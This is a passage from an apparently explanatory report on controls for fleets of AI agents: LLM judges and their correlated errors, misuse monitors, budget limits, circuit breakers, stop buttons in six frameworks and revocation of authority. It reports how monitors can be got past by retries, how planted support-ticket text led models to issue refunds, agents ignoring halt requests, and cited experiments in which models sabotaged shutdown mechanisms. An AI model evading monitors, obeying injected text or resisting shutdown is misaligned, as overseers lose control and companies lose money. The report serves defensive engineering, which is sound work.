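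If each task had involved 20 reviewed actions, a false-alarm rate of only about 1.6% per action would have been enough to produce Hagag and colleagues' 28%.

In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be fully independent. A judge may repeatedly flag one unusual but legitimate task and never flag a routine one. With 20 hand-offs per task and a 2% false-alarm rate, the share of interrupted tasks could range from 2%, if all the false alarms fall on the same tasks, to 40%, if no task has more than one.

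Another problem is that most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. If one hand-off in a thousand is malicious, and the judge catches 90% of those and wrongly stops 2% of the rest, only about one alarm in 23 is real. People who investigate the alarms will soon expect them to be false.

Adding more judges can help, depending on how a company combines their verdicts. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly stop 2% of sound hand-offs. If their errors are independent, the results are:

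| Rule | Attacks missed | Sound tasks interrupted (20 hand-offs) |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 10% | 33.2% |
| Any of three can block | 0.1% | 70.2% |
| Two of three must agree to block | 2.8% | 2.3% |

In the table, a majority vote does much better than a single judge on both measures, but that advantage disappears if all three judges fail on the same cases. Every rule then gives the same result as a single judge and misses 10% of attacks. If half of each judge's misses come from a weakness that all three share, and the rest are independent, about 5% of attacks still get past all three judges. That is roughly fifty times the rate if all their misses were independent.

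Judges built on the same model will probably tend to make the same mistakes. They learned from the same data, so they share knowledge gaps and tend to find the same explanations plausible. Telling one judge to act as a lawyer and another as an accountant changes their instructions but not the underlying model. *Agent-Canary-Mas* acknowledges this problem in its own evaluation, where the judge used the same model as the agents, and recommends independent judging and more human review. It does not measure how much the judge's errors overlapped with the agents'.

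Using models from different companies should help, but the judges also need independent evidence. If three different models receive only the orchestrator's request to pay Maria's supplier, all three will be missing the fact that the account number came from hidden text. A simple program that looks up the supplier's record would add more protection than a fourth model reading the same request.

### When every step looks acceptable

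Steps that are acceptable individually can be harmful in combination. Suppose one agent looks up salaries to prepare a budget, another puts the budget in a shared folder, and a third gives an outside accountant access to the folder. Each agent has a legitimate reason for its step, but together they disclose everyone's salary to an outsider. A judge that reviews each action alone may approve all three. OpenAI therefore wants companies to test combinations of capabilities, such as access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages outside the company.

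Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much better a monitor detects misuse when it sees the conversation history. Their benchmark has about 6,200 artificial conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look harmless. In others, a tool result contains a prompt injection. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78% of the split-up goals, while one that saw the whole conversation caught 96%.

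The researchers also checked when each monitor raised its first alarm. They counted an alarm as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that achieved the goal. The monitor that saw the whole conversation raised a well-timed first alarm in 17% of harmful cases, compared with 33% for the monitor that saw a single message. It usually raised the alarm too early, often at a preparatory step that did no harm by itself. An early alarm may still prevent the harm, but a person who investigates may find nothing wrong and let the task continue.

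The monitor's performance also depended on what it was asked to judge. When it looked for harmful intent in the conversation as a whole, it was hardly better than chance at recognising prompt injections. When Pramod and colleagues had it judge the agent's current action using the same history, it caught 99.7% of them. Its timing on split-up goals also improved, to 43%. The best timing, 50%, came from using one model call to pick out relevant passages and another to judge only those. This fits earlier work by Arike and colleagues, which Pramod and colleagues cite, showing that monitors often do better when given less information.

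All of these conversations had one central agent, and a single model wrote both the agent's replies and the tool results. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* warns that when a team of agents does the work, records of how the task was split up often stay with individual agents, where no central monitor can see them. Hagag and colleagues' guardian had a memory of earlier actions but still did not measurably reduce collusion. There is therefore fairly good evidence that reviewing a sequence works for a single agent, but little yet that it works across a team.

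Reviewing the sequence also takes a lot of computation. A judge that rereads everything after each of 20 messages reads 210 messages, compared with 20 if it reads each one once. For 100 messages, the total is 5,050. Reusing earlier computation can save some of this work, and a company could review the full history only before important actions. But a judge with access to the full history also sees all the confidential material in it, so it becomes another system to protect. If part of the work takes place at another company, the judge may not be able to see it.

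### Whether a judge can be the only barrier

Under OpenAI's rule against relying on advisory checks alone, a judge that only makes recommendations cannot be the last barrier before a payment. OpenAI wants limits enforced as close as possible to the system they protect. For Maria, that means enforcing them at the payment system rather than in the orchestrator.

Chennabasappa and colleagues give the judge a larger role, arguing that agents need a monitor as a final layer of defence because no deterministic solution to these risks exists. They also recommend several layers, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI describes "guardian agents", which quickly evaluate and authorise an agent's access, as a helpful enforcement measure.

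Some enforced checks are more reliable than others. A harness can make a judge's verdict binding, as Hagag and colleagues did when their monitor blocked actions, but the verdict may still be wrong. A rule that refuses any account missing from the supplier register gives the same answer every time, however persuasive the request is.

This matters most when an attacker can keep trying. If a judge has an independent 10% chance of missing each attempt, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Retries let honest agents finish their work in Hagag and colleagues' experiments, but they could also help a compromised agent get past the judge. A company can limit this risk by stopping an agent after several refusals, though it will then also stop some honest agents.

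OpenAI's position is the safer one for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse. It would be sensible to let a judge stop such an action but never authorise it alone. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* applies a similar rule to groups of agents. Even if they all agree on a change, it must pass fixed checks before it takes effect. Three of Maria's agents might agree that the new account is genuine only because they all relied on the same invoice.

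*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises against using a monitor's scores to train the agents it watches, because the agents could learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better.

Some decisions have no good fixed rule. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' code-review test, for example, only something that reads a public comment can tell whether it reveals a secret. A company in this position has to accept the judge's error rate, have a person approve each comment, or keep the secret from any agent that can post in public.

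## Limits that count the whole fleet: budget overruns and circuit breakers

Some actions do harm only in large numbers, so a judge that checks whether each action looks acceptable may miss the harm. Suppose a company runs 500 agents and lets each one write to a shared database 20 times a minute. Together they can make 10,000 writes a minute. If the database can handle only 3,000, the agents can overload it without any of them exceeding its own limit.

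Overspending works the same way and leaves better records, because model providers eventually bill for every token (a short piece of text) that an agent reads or writes.

### Overspending in 21 agent projects

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) looked for reports of overspending by searching the GitHub issues of 21 popular projects for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of the 167 candidates. Of these 110, 63 are users' reports of an actual incident. Most of the other 47 are requests for a spending limit or admissions by developers that their software lacks a working one.

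Khan chose projects partly because someone had already reported overspending in them, so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is. In a second sample of 20 projects, chosen by popularity alone, 12 had at least one report that seemed to qualify.

Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause:

- **Retry loops (27).** An agent keeps repeating a step that fails.
- **Poor cost tracking (22).** The software shows a cost of zero, or one that is far too low.
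- **Growing input (13).** Each call to the model includes more text than the last.
- **Growing storage (13).** The agent saves far more data than it needs.
- **No working budget (12).** The software has no spending limit, or the limit is faulty.
- **Delegation (11).** Agents start too many others, or several spend at once.
- **Other causes (12).** The software ignores a setting, or an image uses far more tokens than expected.

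These categories are rough. A second person who sorted the same entries agreed with Khan only moderately about the causes. (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44.)

Khan's dataset, *token budgets catalog* (2026), describes individual cases. Claude Code got stuck repeatedly summarising its own conversation to save space, and one user spent $235 in four days. A user of Aider, another coding tool, spent $83 in a day because the tool kept resending requests after it hit the provider's rate limit. A session of the agent OpenClaw made 123 calls to Anthropic's Opus model in 16 minutes, with no cap. That cost only $4.85, but the same pace would cost over $430 a day. The largest loss was about 2,000 euros in a few days.

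Khan found no case in which a limit stopped the overspending before a user had paid. This is partly due to the method, since people rarely file bug reports about limits that worked. The catalogue is also weak evidence about fleets, because only a tenth of its entries are mainly about delegation.

### Dividing a budget instead of copying it

Attenuation, the rule that an agent cannot delegate more authority than it has, does not stop a group of agents from overspending. If an orchestrator with a $2 limit starts ten sub-agents and gives each a $2 limit, it follows the rule, but the sub-agents can spend $20 in total.

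*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes this problem for agents that rewrite their own software. If an agent that may spend 100 units creates two successors and both inherit the whole grant, they can spend 200 units in total while each stays within the original grant. Zhu and Wang's rule is that creating successors must divide the existing authority rather than copy it.

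Khan's fix applies the same rule to spending, using the programming language Rust. Rust can require a value to have exactly one owner. If a program hands over such a value and later tries to use the original, the program will not compile. Khan's library treats budgets this way, so splitting a $5 budget to give a sub-agent $1 uses up the original and creates two new budgets, of $4 and $1. The sub-agent can return what it doesn't spend.

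Khan tested this with three sub-agents running at the same time. Each tried to make a model call that cost 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), and their combined limit was 60. In the faulty version, each sub-agent checked the shared balance, made its call and only then recorded the cost. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so together they spent 69. The safer versions reserved a cautious estimate of 31 units before each call and refused the call if the budget could not cover that amount.

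| How the sub-agents share the limit | Limit | Calls made | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counter, cost recorded afterwards | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| One counter, cost reserved beforehand | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Divided budget | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Divided budget | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Khan ran each version 30 times, but the runs were nearly identical, so they amount to a demonstration more than a statistical test.

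The third row shows a drawback of dividing a budget. Each sub-agent got 20 units but had to reserve 31, so none could work. A shared counter makes better use of a small budget, but the programmer has to remember to reserve the units first. Khan acknowledges that a correctly written counter in Python, the language of most agent frameworks, keeps to the limit just as well. The Rust version's advantage is that the faulty program does not compile.

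Few developers benefit from that advantage at present, because none of the 21 projects uses Rust and the library works only within one running program. The default estimates are wasteful, averaging 6.2 times the real cost. The library also depends on the provider to report costs honestly. When Khan simulated a provider that reported half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 runs exceeded their limit.

### One counter for each task and each resource

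Agents often run as separate programs, which makes it easy to give each one the full budget by accident. Microsoft's *TokenOps*, a post about a cost-control tool, describes this bug in the developers' own test system. A research agent passed its findings to a summarising agent, and the whole task had a limit of $2. Each agent counted its own spending from zero, so together they could spend $4 while passing every check.

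Microsoft fixed this by giving each task an identifier that is passed along at every hand-off, and recording all spending under that identifier in one shared ledger. By default, an agent reads a local copy of the ledger and updates the shared one just after each call. This is fast, but the copy can be slightly out of date, so agents running at the same time may still overspend a little. A strict check avoids this but requires a network request before every call.

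Docker's *Budget*, the documentation for a feature of its agent software, also treats a budget as shared between agents. Docker points out that if every agent had its own copy, a task could multiply its limit by starting more sub-agents. However, one busy agent can use up most of a shared budget. When Khan let four sub-agents share five cents, they made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls.

Docker checks its limits only between an agent's turns, so an agent can finish an expensive turn after the budget has run out. Ten sub-agents working in parallel could each do this. Docker also keeps its counters in memory, and restarting the server resets them even when the conversation continues, so an agent that could trigger a restart could give itself a new budget. Zhu and Wang's ledger, by contrast, still counts authority as spent after someone restores an earlier version of an agent.

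The task identifier needs similar protection. The harness should attach it, because an agent that chose its own identifier could present each sub-agent as a new task with a full budget.

If the 500 agents were working on 500 different tasks, even an accurate counter for each task would not detect the overloaded database. The database therefore needs its own counter for all writes, no matter who requests them. Similarly, if the attacker's account number appeared in 200 invoices at Maria's company, each payment might be within its task's limit, but a counter in the payment system could detect after a few payments that an account nobody had used before was suddenly receiving a lot of money.

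### How one request produces 363 agents

Fan-out is the number of other agents that each agent may start, and depth is the number of generations. If each agent may start three others, to a depth of five, one request can produce this many descendants:

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363

No agent has started more than three others, so checking each agent separately would reveal no problem. If every agent also received a copy of a $2 budget, the original agent and its descendants could spend a total of $728.

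Depth usually matters more than fan-out, because each extra generation multiplies the number of new agents. Reducing the depth from five to three leaves 39 descendants, while reducing the fan-out from three to two leaves 62. A company can also cap the total, for example at 50 descendants per task, regardless of depth or fan-out.

Dividing a budget among sub-agents partly limits how many levels deep they can delegate. If the original agent has $2, and each agent keeps a quarter of its budget and gives a quarter to each of three sub-agents, an agent five levels below the original gets about a fifth of a cent, which may not pay for a single model call. But a budget is a poor limit on other kinds of harm, since a very cheap call can delete a customer's records. A company still needs separate caps on the number of agents and on important actions.

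These caps have to count correctly, or they will block legitimate work. In a case from *token budgets catalog*, a user of OpenAI's Codex started 24 sub-agents over nine rounds of work and closed 14. The software did not free enough slots for new ones, and from the fourth round the user could not start any more. A maintainer closed the report and said the behaviour was intended.

Zhu and Wang limit both what a family of agents may use over its lifetime and what its active members may do at any moment, because a cap on the total does not control how much happens at once. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test scenarios, in two different setups. This shows that the rules can work together in software, but not how they would perform in a company's daily operations.

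### Closed, open and half-open

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that suspends activity when a measured quantity passes a threshold. Software engineers use the pattern mainly to protect programs from services that have stopped working properly. If an accounting program sends requests to a bank, for example, the breaker has three states:

1. **Closed.** Requests go through as normal, and the breaker counts failures. The name comes from electrical circuits, in which current flows when the circuit is closed.
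2. **Open.** After too many failures, the breaker refuses new requests immediately. The program stops wasting time on them, and the bank's server gets a chance to recover.
3. **Half-open.** After a waiting period, the breaker lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, it closes again, and if they fail, it reopens.

(This has nothing to do with the training method called circuit breakers, which changes a language model's internal representations to interrupt harmful outputs.)

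This design suits an agent that keeps retrying a failed request, as Aider did. It works less well when the requests succeed. If all 10,000 database writes went through, a breaker that counts only errors would stay closed. A breaker for agents should also count writes, spending, new sub-agents and repeated actions.

The half-open state, in which the breaker lets a trial request through to test for recovery, is also less reliable for agents. A successful trial request is good evidence that a bank's server has recovered, but an agent stuck in a loop can also make a successful request. Microsoft therefore keeps its breaker open until a person resumes the task.

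Microsoft's tool tries to change what the agents do before it halts a task. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and instructs the agent to answer with what it has. If an agent keeps repeating an action, the tool first sends a correction and halts the task only if the repetition continues. In Microsoft's own test of 27 runs, the average cost fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the share of runs that finished within their limit rose from 67% to 96%. The test was small, and these figures do not measure the quality of the answers. Microsoft acknowledges that a cost limit cannot detect wrong answers.

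### When one faulty agent stops everyone

A breaker for the whole fleet can turn one agent's fault into an outage for every agent. Suppose the 500 agents normally make four writes a minute each, for a total of 2,000, and a breaker stops all writes when the total passes 3,000. If one agent gets stuck in a loop and makes 1,200 writes a minute, the breaker opens and the other 499 agents can't write either. An attacker could cause this outage by planting text that sends a single agent into a loop.

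This is a good reason to combine a fleet-wide breaker with per-agent limits rather than drop it. If each agent is limited to 20 writes a minute, a single faulty agent can add only 16 to the normal total. The fleet's breaker would open only if 63 agents reached their maximum, and by then more than one is probably faulty.

Between these two levels, a company can use breakers that stop less of the work:

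- A task breaker stops all the agents working on one request. Microsoft's breaker works this way.
- A group breaker stops the agents of one department, or all those that use the same version of a model.
- A resource breaker blocks one kind of access, such as writes to the database. Agents can still read from it and do other work.

The narrower breakers should normally open first. The fleet-wide breaker is still useful when a fault affects many tasks and groups at once, such as a bad update to instructions that all agents share. Each group might then stay below its own threshold while the total keeps rising.

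Some breakers can also slow work down without stopping it. The database could queue extra writes, which would protect it while healthy agents continued more slowly. Delay is a poor choice for payments to a suspicious account, because it doesn't prevent fraud unless someone investigates before the payments go through.

### Circuit breakers in AWS's guidance

AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration* sets out five levels of maturity for companies that run several agents together. At the first level, "Initial", the agents share one network without internal barriers, and nobody monitors how they work together. The second, "Emerging", separates agents into basic groups and adds logs. Circuit breakers first appear at the third level, "Defined", along with signed messages and checks on the input to each workflow.

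At the fourth level, "Proactive", the company measures how its agents normally coordinate and looks for deviations. The fifth level, "Optimized", adds continuous checks on the boundaries between groups and regular practice in responding to incidents.

AWS warns against monitoring only the health of each agent, because a sudden rise in messages between agents or an unexpected connection can then go unnoticed. But AWS does not specify in its levels whether a circuit breaker should count one agent's actions or all agents' combined. A company could reach the third level with a breaker on each workflow and still miss the 10,000 writes a minute. If many of its agents share a database, the company should put a counter on that database without waiting for the fourth level.

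## Whether stop buttons stop: six agent frameworks tested

A circuit breaker that halts a task and a manager who rejects a payment both rely on the agent's software to carry out the decision. Developers usually get the code for this from an agent framework, which has ready-made controls for pausing a run until someone approves an action, cancelling the run or setting a time limit. Khan, who also catalogued the budget overruns, tested such controls in six open-source frameworks and reported the results in *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint published in July 2026 and revised in August.

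Khan argues that someone who uses these controls assumes four things:

- During a pause for approval, nothing that depends on the decision takes effect.
- A rejected action never happens.
- Resuming a run repeats nothing that the agent has already done.
- Nothing takes effect after a cancellation or a timeout.

None of the six frameworks met all the assumptions that applied to it. Khan mostly tested them with scripts in place of language models, so the failures come from the frameworks rather than a model's choices.

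### How an action gets past the stop

Frameworks often run several branches of a task at once, and pausing one does not pause the others. Khan calls this a sibling leak. Suppose Maria's orchestrator proposes a change to the supplier's bank details and a payment to the new account. The payment has no approval step of its own, because the developer assumed a pause would stop the whole run.

- **10:00:00** The framework starts both branches.
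- **10:00:01** One branch pauses and asks Maria to approve the new bank details.
- **10:00:01** The other branch makes the payment.
- **10:02:00** Maria rejects the new details, but the money has gone.

Maria could not have prevented this by answering faster, because in Khan's tests the other branch finished its action before the framework let anyone respond.

Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled alongside an approval step took effect during the pause, but all 363 actions that came after the approval in the same branch waited for the decision. A developer can prevent actions from taking effect early by putting the approval before the branches split, though every branch then has to wait.

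A different failure occurs when a framework resumes a run by restarting the step that was in progress:

- **10:00** A step pays the invoice, then pauses to ask Maria whether to send the supplier a confirmation.
- **10:05** Maria approves the confirmation.
- **10:05** The framework restarts the step from the beginning and pays the invoice again.

LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, warns developers in its documentation that code before a pause runs again when a run resumes. LangChain's *durable execution* recommends wrapping any action with outside effects in a "task", so that the framework reuses the saved result instead of repeating the action. A reply in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, calls the repetition "the contract" and suggests moving the earlier work into a separate step. Developers therefore have fair notice, but the person who clicks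 "approve" probably hasn't read these warnings.

Cancellation can fail because the framework stops waiting for a tool without stopping the tool itself:

- **10:00:00** The agent starts a payment tool, which runs in its own thread, a part of the program that works alongside the rest.
- **10:00:01** Maria cancels the run, and the framework reports that it has ended.
- **10:00:02** The thread, which is still running, makes the payment.

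Khan calls this an orphaned effect. Python can interrupt some tools while they wait for a reply, but these frameworks could not stop a tool running in a separate thread. So two tools that do the same job may respond differently to the same cancel button, and the person pressing it cannot tell which kind is running. In JavaScript, even the kind of tool that Python could interrupt kept running. Someone replying in another LangChain forum thread, *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, advised against cancelling a run from outside and did not know of any official way to force a running LangGraph workflow to stop.

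Timeouts can fail in much the same way:

- **10:00:00** The agent starts a payment with a limit of 30 seconds.
- **10:00:30** The framework reports a timeout, and the orchestrator concludes that the payment failed.
- **10:00:35** The payment goes through.

If the orchestrator tries again at 10:00:31, the company may pay twice.

### Which frameworks failed

| Framework | Acts in another branch during a pause | Repeats an action on resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
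|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, with threads | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, with threads | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, with threads | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, with threads | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | Reports the timeout only after the action |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

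In every framework that leaked during a pause, rejecting the action did not stop it either, because it had already happened. CrewAI could not leak this way because it asks for human feedback only after a tool has run. It also keeps the caller waiting past the time limit until the tool finishes, so the time limit does not stop the action.

Neither LangGraph nor Microsoft's framework had a time limit for a whole run in the version tested, so their timeout results come from a deadline that Khan set in the surrounding program.

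The differences between frameworks show that some of the failures are avoidable. The three frameworks that repeated nothing had kept a record of completed work. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not allow a time limit on a kind of tool that it could not reliably interrupt, which is less misleading than offering a limit that may not work.

Moving to a more robust system solves only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a workflow engine that records completed steps to recover from crashes. Temporal repeated nothing when it resumed, but actions in other branches still took effect during a pause, and some tools still acted after a cancellation or timeout. Temporal at least documents that a tool has to check in regularly to learn of a cancellation, and a tool that did so stopped properly.

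LangGraph's maintainers have acknowledged part of the problem. One of them opened a public issue about a step with two pending approvals that runs again after only one is answered. As of July 2026 the issue was still open as a requested improvement, although the maintainers had merged a partial fix and closed three related bugs in January. Khan separately reported that a crash while LangGraph saves its progress can make a completed step run again. Several other developers reproduced that bug, and three proposed code changes would fix it.

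The main results still come from one author's preprint, which tested specific versions of the software, including LangGraph 1.2.7, LangGraph.js 1.4.7 and CrewAI 1.15.1. Dantuluri and Sundi's permission tests used later releases of LangGraph and CrewAI, so a company should run Khan's published tests on the version it uses.

### How often it happens

Knowing that a framework allows a failure does not show how often failures occur. Khan therefore measured how often models produced a risky plan, meaning one that requested an important action, such as a refund or a deletion, in the same turn as a harmless lookup. Khan gave models ten invented tasks, a hundred times each, and counted these plans. Khan then ran four of the models, or closely related ones, live in LangGraph on three of the tasks most likely to produce such a plan.

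| Model | Risky plans, ten tasks | Leaks in live runs, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek (a different version in each test) | 0% | 0 of 300 |

In total, 215 of the 1,200 live runs leaked. Whenever a model proposed the risky plan, the important action took effect during the pause. Runs with GPT-4o also leaked in LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

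The figure of 215 is weaker evidence about real systems than it seems, because Khan's live workflow put the approval in one branch and the important action in another, so every risky plan was bound to leak. If a developer had attached the approval to the refund, the refund would have waited, and only the harmless lookup would have run during the pause. The greater danger is a plan with two important actions, only one of which waits for approval.

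Khan looked for both kinds of plan in τ-bench, an independent benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. GPT-4o and Claude mostly gathered information first, then made changes one at a time. In 71 turns that included an important action, neither model combined that action with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 turns of this kind, and Claude never did.

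This habit depends heavily on the task. When Khan wrote tasks with two independent actions, such as releasing software and announcing the release, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks are not unusual in τ-bench, where the reference solutions require at least two changes in 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks.

An attacker can also get a model to produce the risky plan. Khan put an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket and gave the ticket to four models 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside other actions 95 times, Llama 19 times, Claude 7 times and Gemini never. In all 121 cases, the refund went through during the pause, in a workflow like the one in the earlier live runs.

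Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 incidents reported by other people. Six involved repeated actions, five parallel approvals and two cancellation. The reports confirm that users run into these problems, but they don't establish how common the problems are, because nobody knows how many runs went well. None of the five reports about parallel approvals describes an action that took effect while an approval was pending, so the sibling leak has been seen only in Khan's tests.

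### A gate that every action must pass

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a program that runs outside the framework. A tool must get a release from SoundGate before it takes any action with an outside effect. Like Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, SoundGate enforces its rules outside the model, but it controls when an action may happen rather than who may take it.

Each request contains an identifier for the run and a key for the action, such as "pay invoice 1042". SoundGate applies four rules:

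- It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
- It refuses a rejected action, even if the agent asks again.
- It refuses an action that it has already released in the same run.
- It refuses every new action from a cancelled run.

If Maria cancels a run while a payment tool is preparing a transfer, the tool may keep running, but SoundGate blocks the transfer when the tool requests it. While an approval is pending, only the action that needs it waits. Other branches can keep reading documents and making plans.

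The key must stay the same when a framework repeats an action. If the software creates a new key each time, SoundGate cannot detect the repeat, and the company may again pay twice. If two different payments in the same run share a key, SoundGate blocks the second, which is inconvenient but safer.

SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had found in the six frameworks, and none of the 1,200 live runs leaked when their actions went through it. Khan then tested whether it interfered with legitimate work. In 20 retail episodes from τ-bench with automatic approval, SoundGate released all 20 requested changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. The agent's success differed with and without SoundGate in eight episodes, three of them in SoundGate's favour. SoundGate had refused nothing, and Khan attributes the differences to random variation. Twenty episodes are too few to rule out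 a small effect on success.

A company using SoundGate would want it to save its decisions to disk before answering, so that a crash could not erase a cancellation. Saving to disk raised the typical delay to about 7 to 11 milliseconds, far less than the time a person takes to approve a payment. With 128 clients at once, SoundGate could still handle about 12,000 requests a second on Khan's computer.

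Khan proved that a mathematical model of SoundGate follows its rules and compared the model with the actual program over 12 million random operations. The testing and proofs uncovered two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice, and Khan fixed both. This is unusually careful work for a research prototype, though the proofs cover only the central logic, not the network or operating system.

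All these results depend on every action passing through SoundGate. The code that connects a Python tool to it is only 22 lines long, but a company first has to find every tool that can affect the outside world. If a developer misses one, SoundGate cannot stop it. Khan therefore recommends that the operating system block the tools' network access to everything except SoundGate, so that a missed tool fails with an error someone will notice. Files and memory shared with other programs need separate restrictions.

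If SoundGate itself goes down, no action can proceed, which Khan considers the right choice for actions that cannot be undone. SoundGate also cannot recall a payment it has already released, and it does not check whether an approval is wise.

SoundGate recognises a cancelled run by its identifier, so a sub-agent working under a different identifier would not be affected when Maria cancels the orchestrator's run. Khan's tests did not cover such hand-offs, but some of the user reports describe cancellations that never reached the deepest active agent. For a cancellation to reach every sub-agent, the harness would have to pass one identifier down the whole delegation chain, as it does for a shared budget.

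### Asking an agent to stop

A simpler approach is to tell the agent to stop and rely on it to obey. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured how well this works. When an agent connects, or while it is working, a server shows it a standard line of text asking it to leave or stop. The method resembles robots.txt, the file a website uses to ask automated visitors to stay away.

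In the point-of-access test, agents had to check a server's free disk space. Their credentials worked, but the login message prohibited automated access. In the mid-task test, agents began checking a server's health and, after their first or second command, received a request to halt.

| Model | Left when refused access | Stopped during a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
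| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of the 3 that registered the message | Not tested |

How a model responds when a server refuses it access does not reliably predict what it will do later. Gemini was less likely than the two OpenAI models to leave after a refusal, but it was the only one of the three that stopped during a task.

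An instruction from the operator can also outweigh the server's request. In a smaller test, Munirathinam told the agents that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o then went ahead in four of five runs, whereas it had left every time without that statement. GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Code still refused. Going ahead may well be the better choice if the owner really has given permission, but an agent cannot easily verify that.

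Milder requests had little effect. When the server asked agents to slow down, they sent about as many commands as before. When it only gave a warning, no agent mentioned it to the operator.

When a halt request appeared in a command's output, the OpenAI models mentioned it in none of 20 runs. When Munirathinam put the same text in the conversation as a message, they mentioned it in all 20 but still finished the remaining checks. The checks were a few harmless commands, so some of the agents may have been wrapping up rather than defying the request, but wrapping up could still do harm if a remaining command were a payment.

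Ignoring a halt request in a tool's output is also not clearly a mistake. The request arrives in untrusted text, just like a prompt injection, and developers want agents to disregard prompt injections. A model would have to recognise which halt requests are genuine.

Munirathinam then used a program in the harness, rather than the model, to stop the agent. The program checked every tool result for the halt line and ended the agent's run when it found it. Across six models, it stopped all 120 runs that received a halt request and none of the 60 that did not. Without the program, the agents stopped in only 28 of 120 runs and carried out 195 further actions in total. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because an agent cannot act after the harness ends its run, and the tools were simulated. The result still shows that the program worked with models that would otherwise have carried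 on.

This program acts on any text in the right format, so an attacker could interrupt a company's agents by planting the halt line in a document. A control that a person operates should therefore reach the harness through an authenticated channel. SoundGate already requires this for approvals and rejections, which must each carry a code that only someone with a secret key can produce.

A request to stop works only if the model notices it, accepts it and puts it ahead of the task, while a barrier outside the model does not depend on the model's cooperation. Munirathinam cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models, despite instructions to allow shutdown, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their work.

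Ending an agent's run prevents its next step but may leave a payment tool running in a separate thread. SoundGate can block that payment, but it doesn't stop the agent from working and spending money on model calls. A company that needs a dependable stop should use both, and withdraw any credentials that would still work at services it doesn't control.

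## Withdrawing authority from every descendant: revocation after a shutdown order

Suppose Maria's company discovers the fraud while its agents are still processing invoices, and orders all of them to stop. It has to both end their runs and revoke their tokens, because neither step accomplishes the other. OpenAI tells companies to verify afterwards that previously issued access and previously delegated work have ended. Stopping the broker from issuing new credentials isn't enough, because tokens already issued keep working until they expire or someone revokes them.

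This verification is difficult because authority can also survive in a queued message, a scheduled job or a reservation at another company.

### Three successful stops and a late payment

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a shutdown in which every check succeeds and the work continues anyway. At Maria's company, which uses an outside payment provider, it might go like this:

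- **10:00:00** The orchestrator sends a payment request to the provider's queue, and the provider reserves the money.
- **10:00:05** The company cancels the task, and the provider acknowledges the cancellation.
- **10:00:06** The company revokes the orchestrator's token.
- **10:00:07** The orchestrator's process exits.
- **10:00:30** A worker agent at the provider takes the request from the queue and makes the payment.

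Khan's tests found cancellations that failed inside a single framework. Here, all three measures work, but each covers less than the company needs:

| What the company observes | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged | The provider accepted the request to cancel. | Work that the provider has already passed on may finish. |
| Token revoked | The authorization server no longer accepts that token. | Other tokens derived from it may still work, and so may jobs that no longer check it. |
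| Process gone | One program has ended. | Its messages and scheduled jobs remain. |

Of the two protocols that connect agents, MCP treats cancellation as a change that takes effect eventually, and A2A specifies only an attempt to cancel. Zhu and Wang consider this reasonable, because a remote service cannot take back an action that has passed the point of no return. But a company should not treat an acknowledgement of a cancellation request as proof that the work has stopped.

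### Retiring a grant and fencing each service

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that withdraws one grant of authority, such as Maria's approval, and then establishes whether anything can still act on it:

1. **Retire the grant.** A ledger permanently records that this version of the grant has ended. In the same step, it fixes the list of services that the shutdown must cover and the list of messages that agents have already sent under the grant.
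2. **Block new delegation.** From that moment, the authorization server refuses to issue, pass on or enlarge any authority under the old version.
3. **Fence each service.** Every service that could carry out an action sets up a barrier at the point where it commits to the action. Once the barrier is in place, the service refuses anything that relies on the retired grant.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message has a unique identifier. For every message on the list, someone has to show that the recipient accepted it, that a fence rejected it or that it expired.
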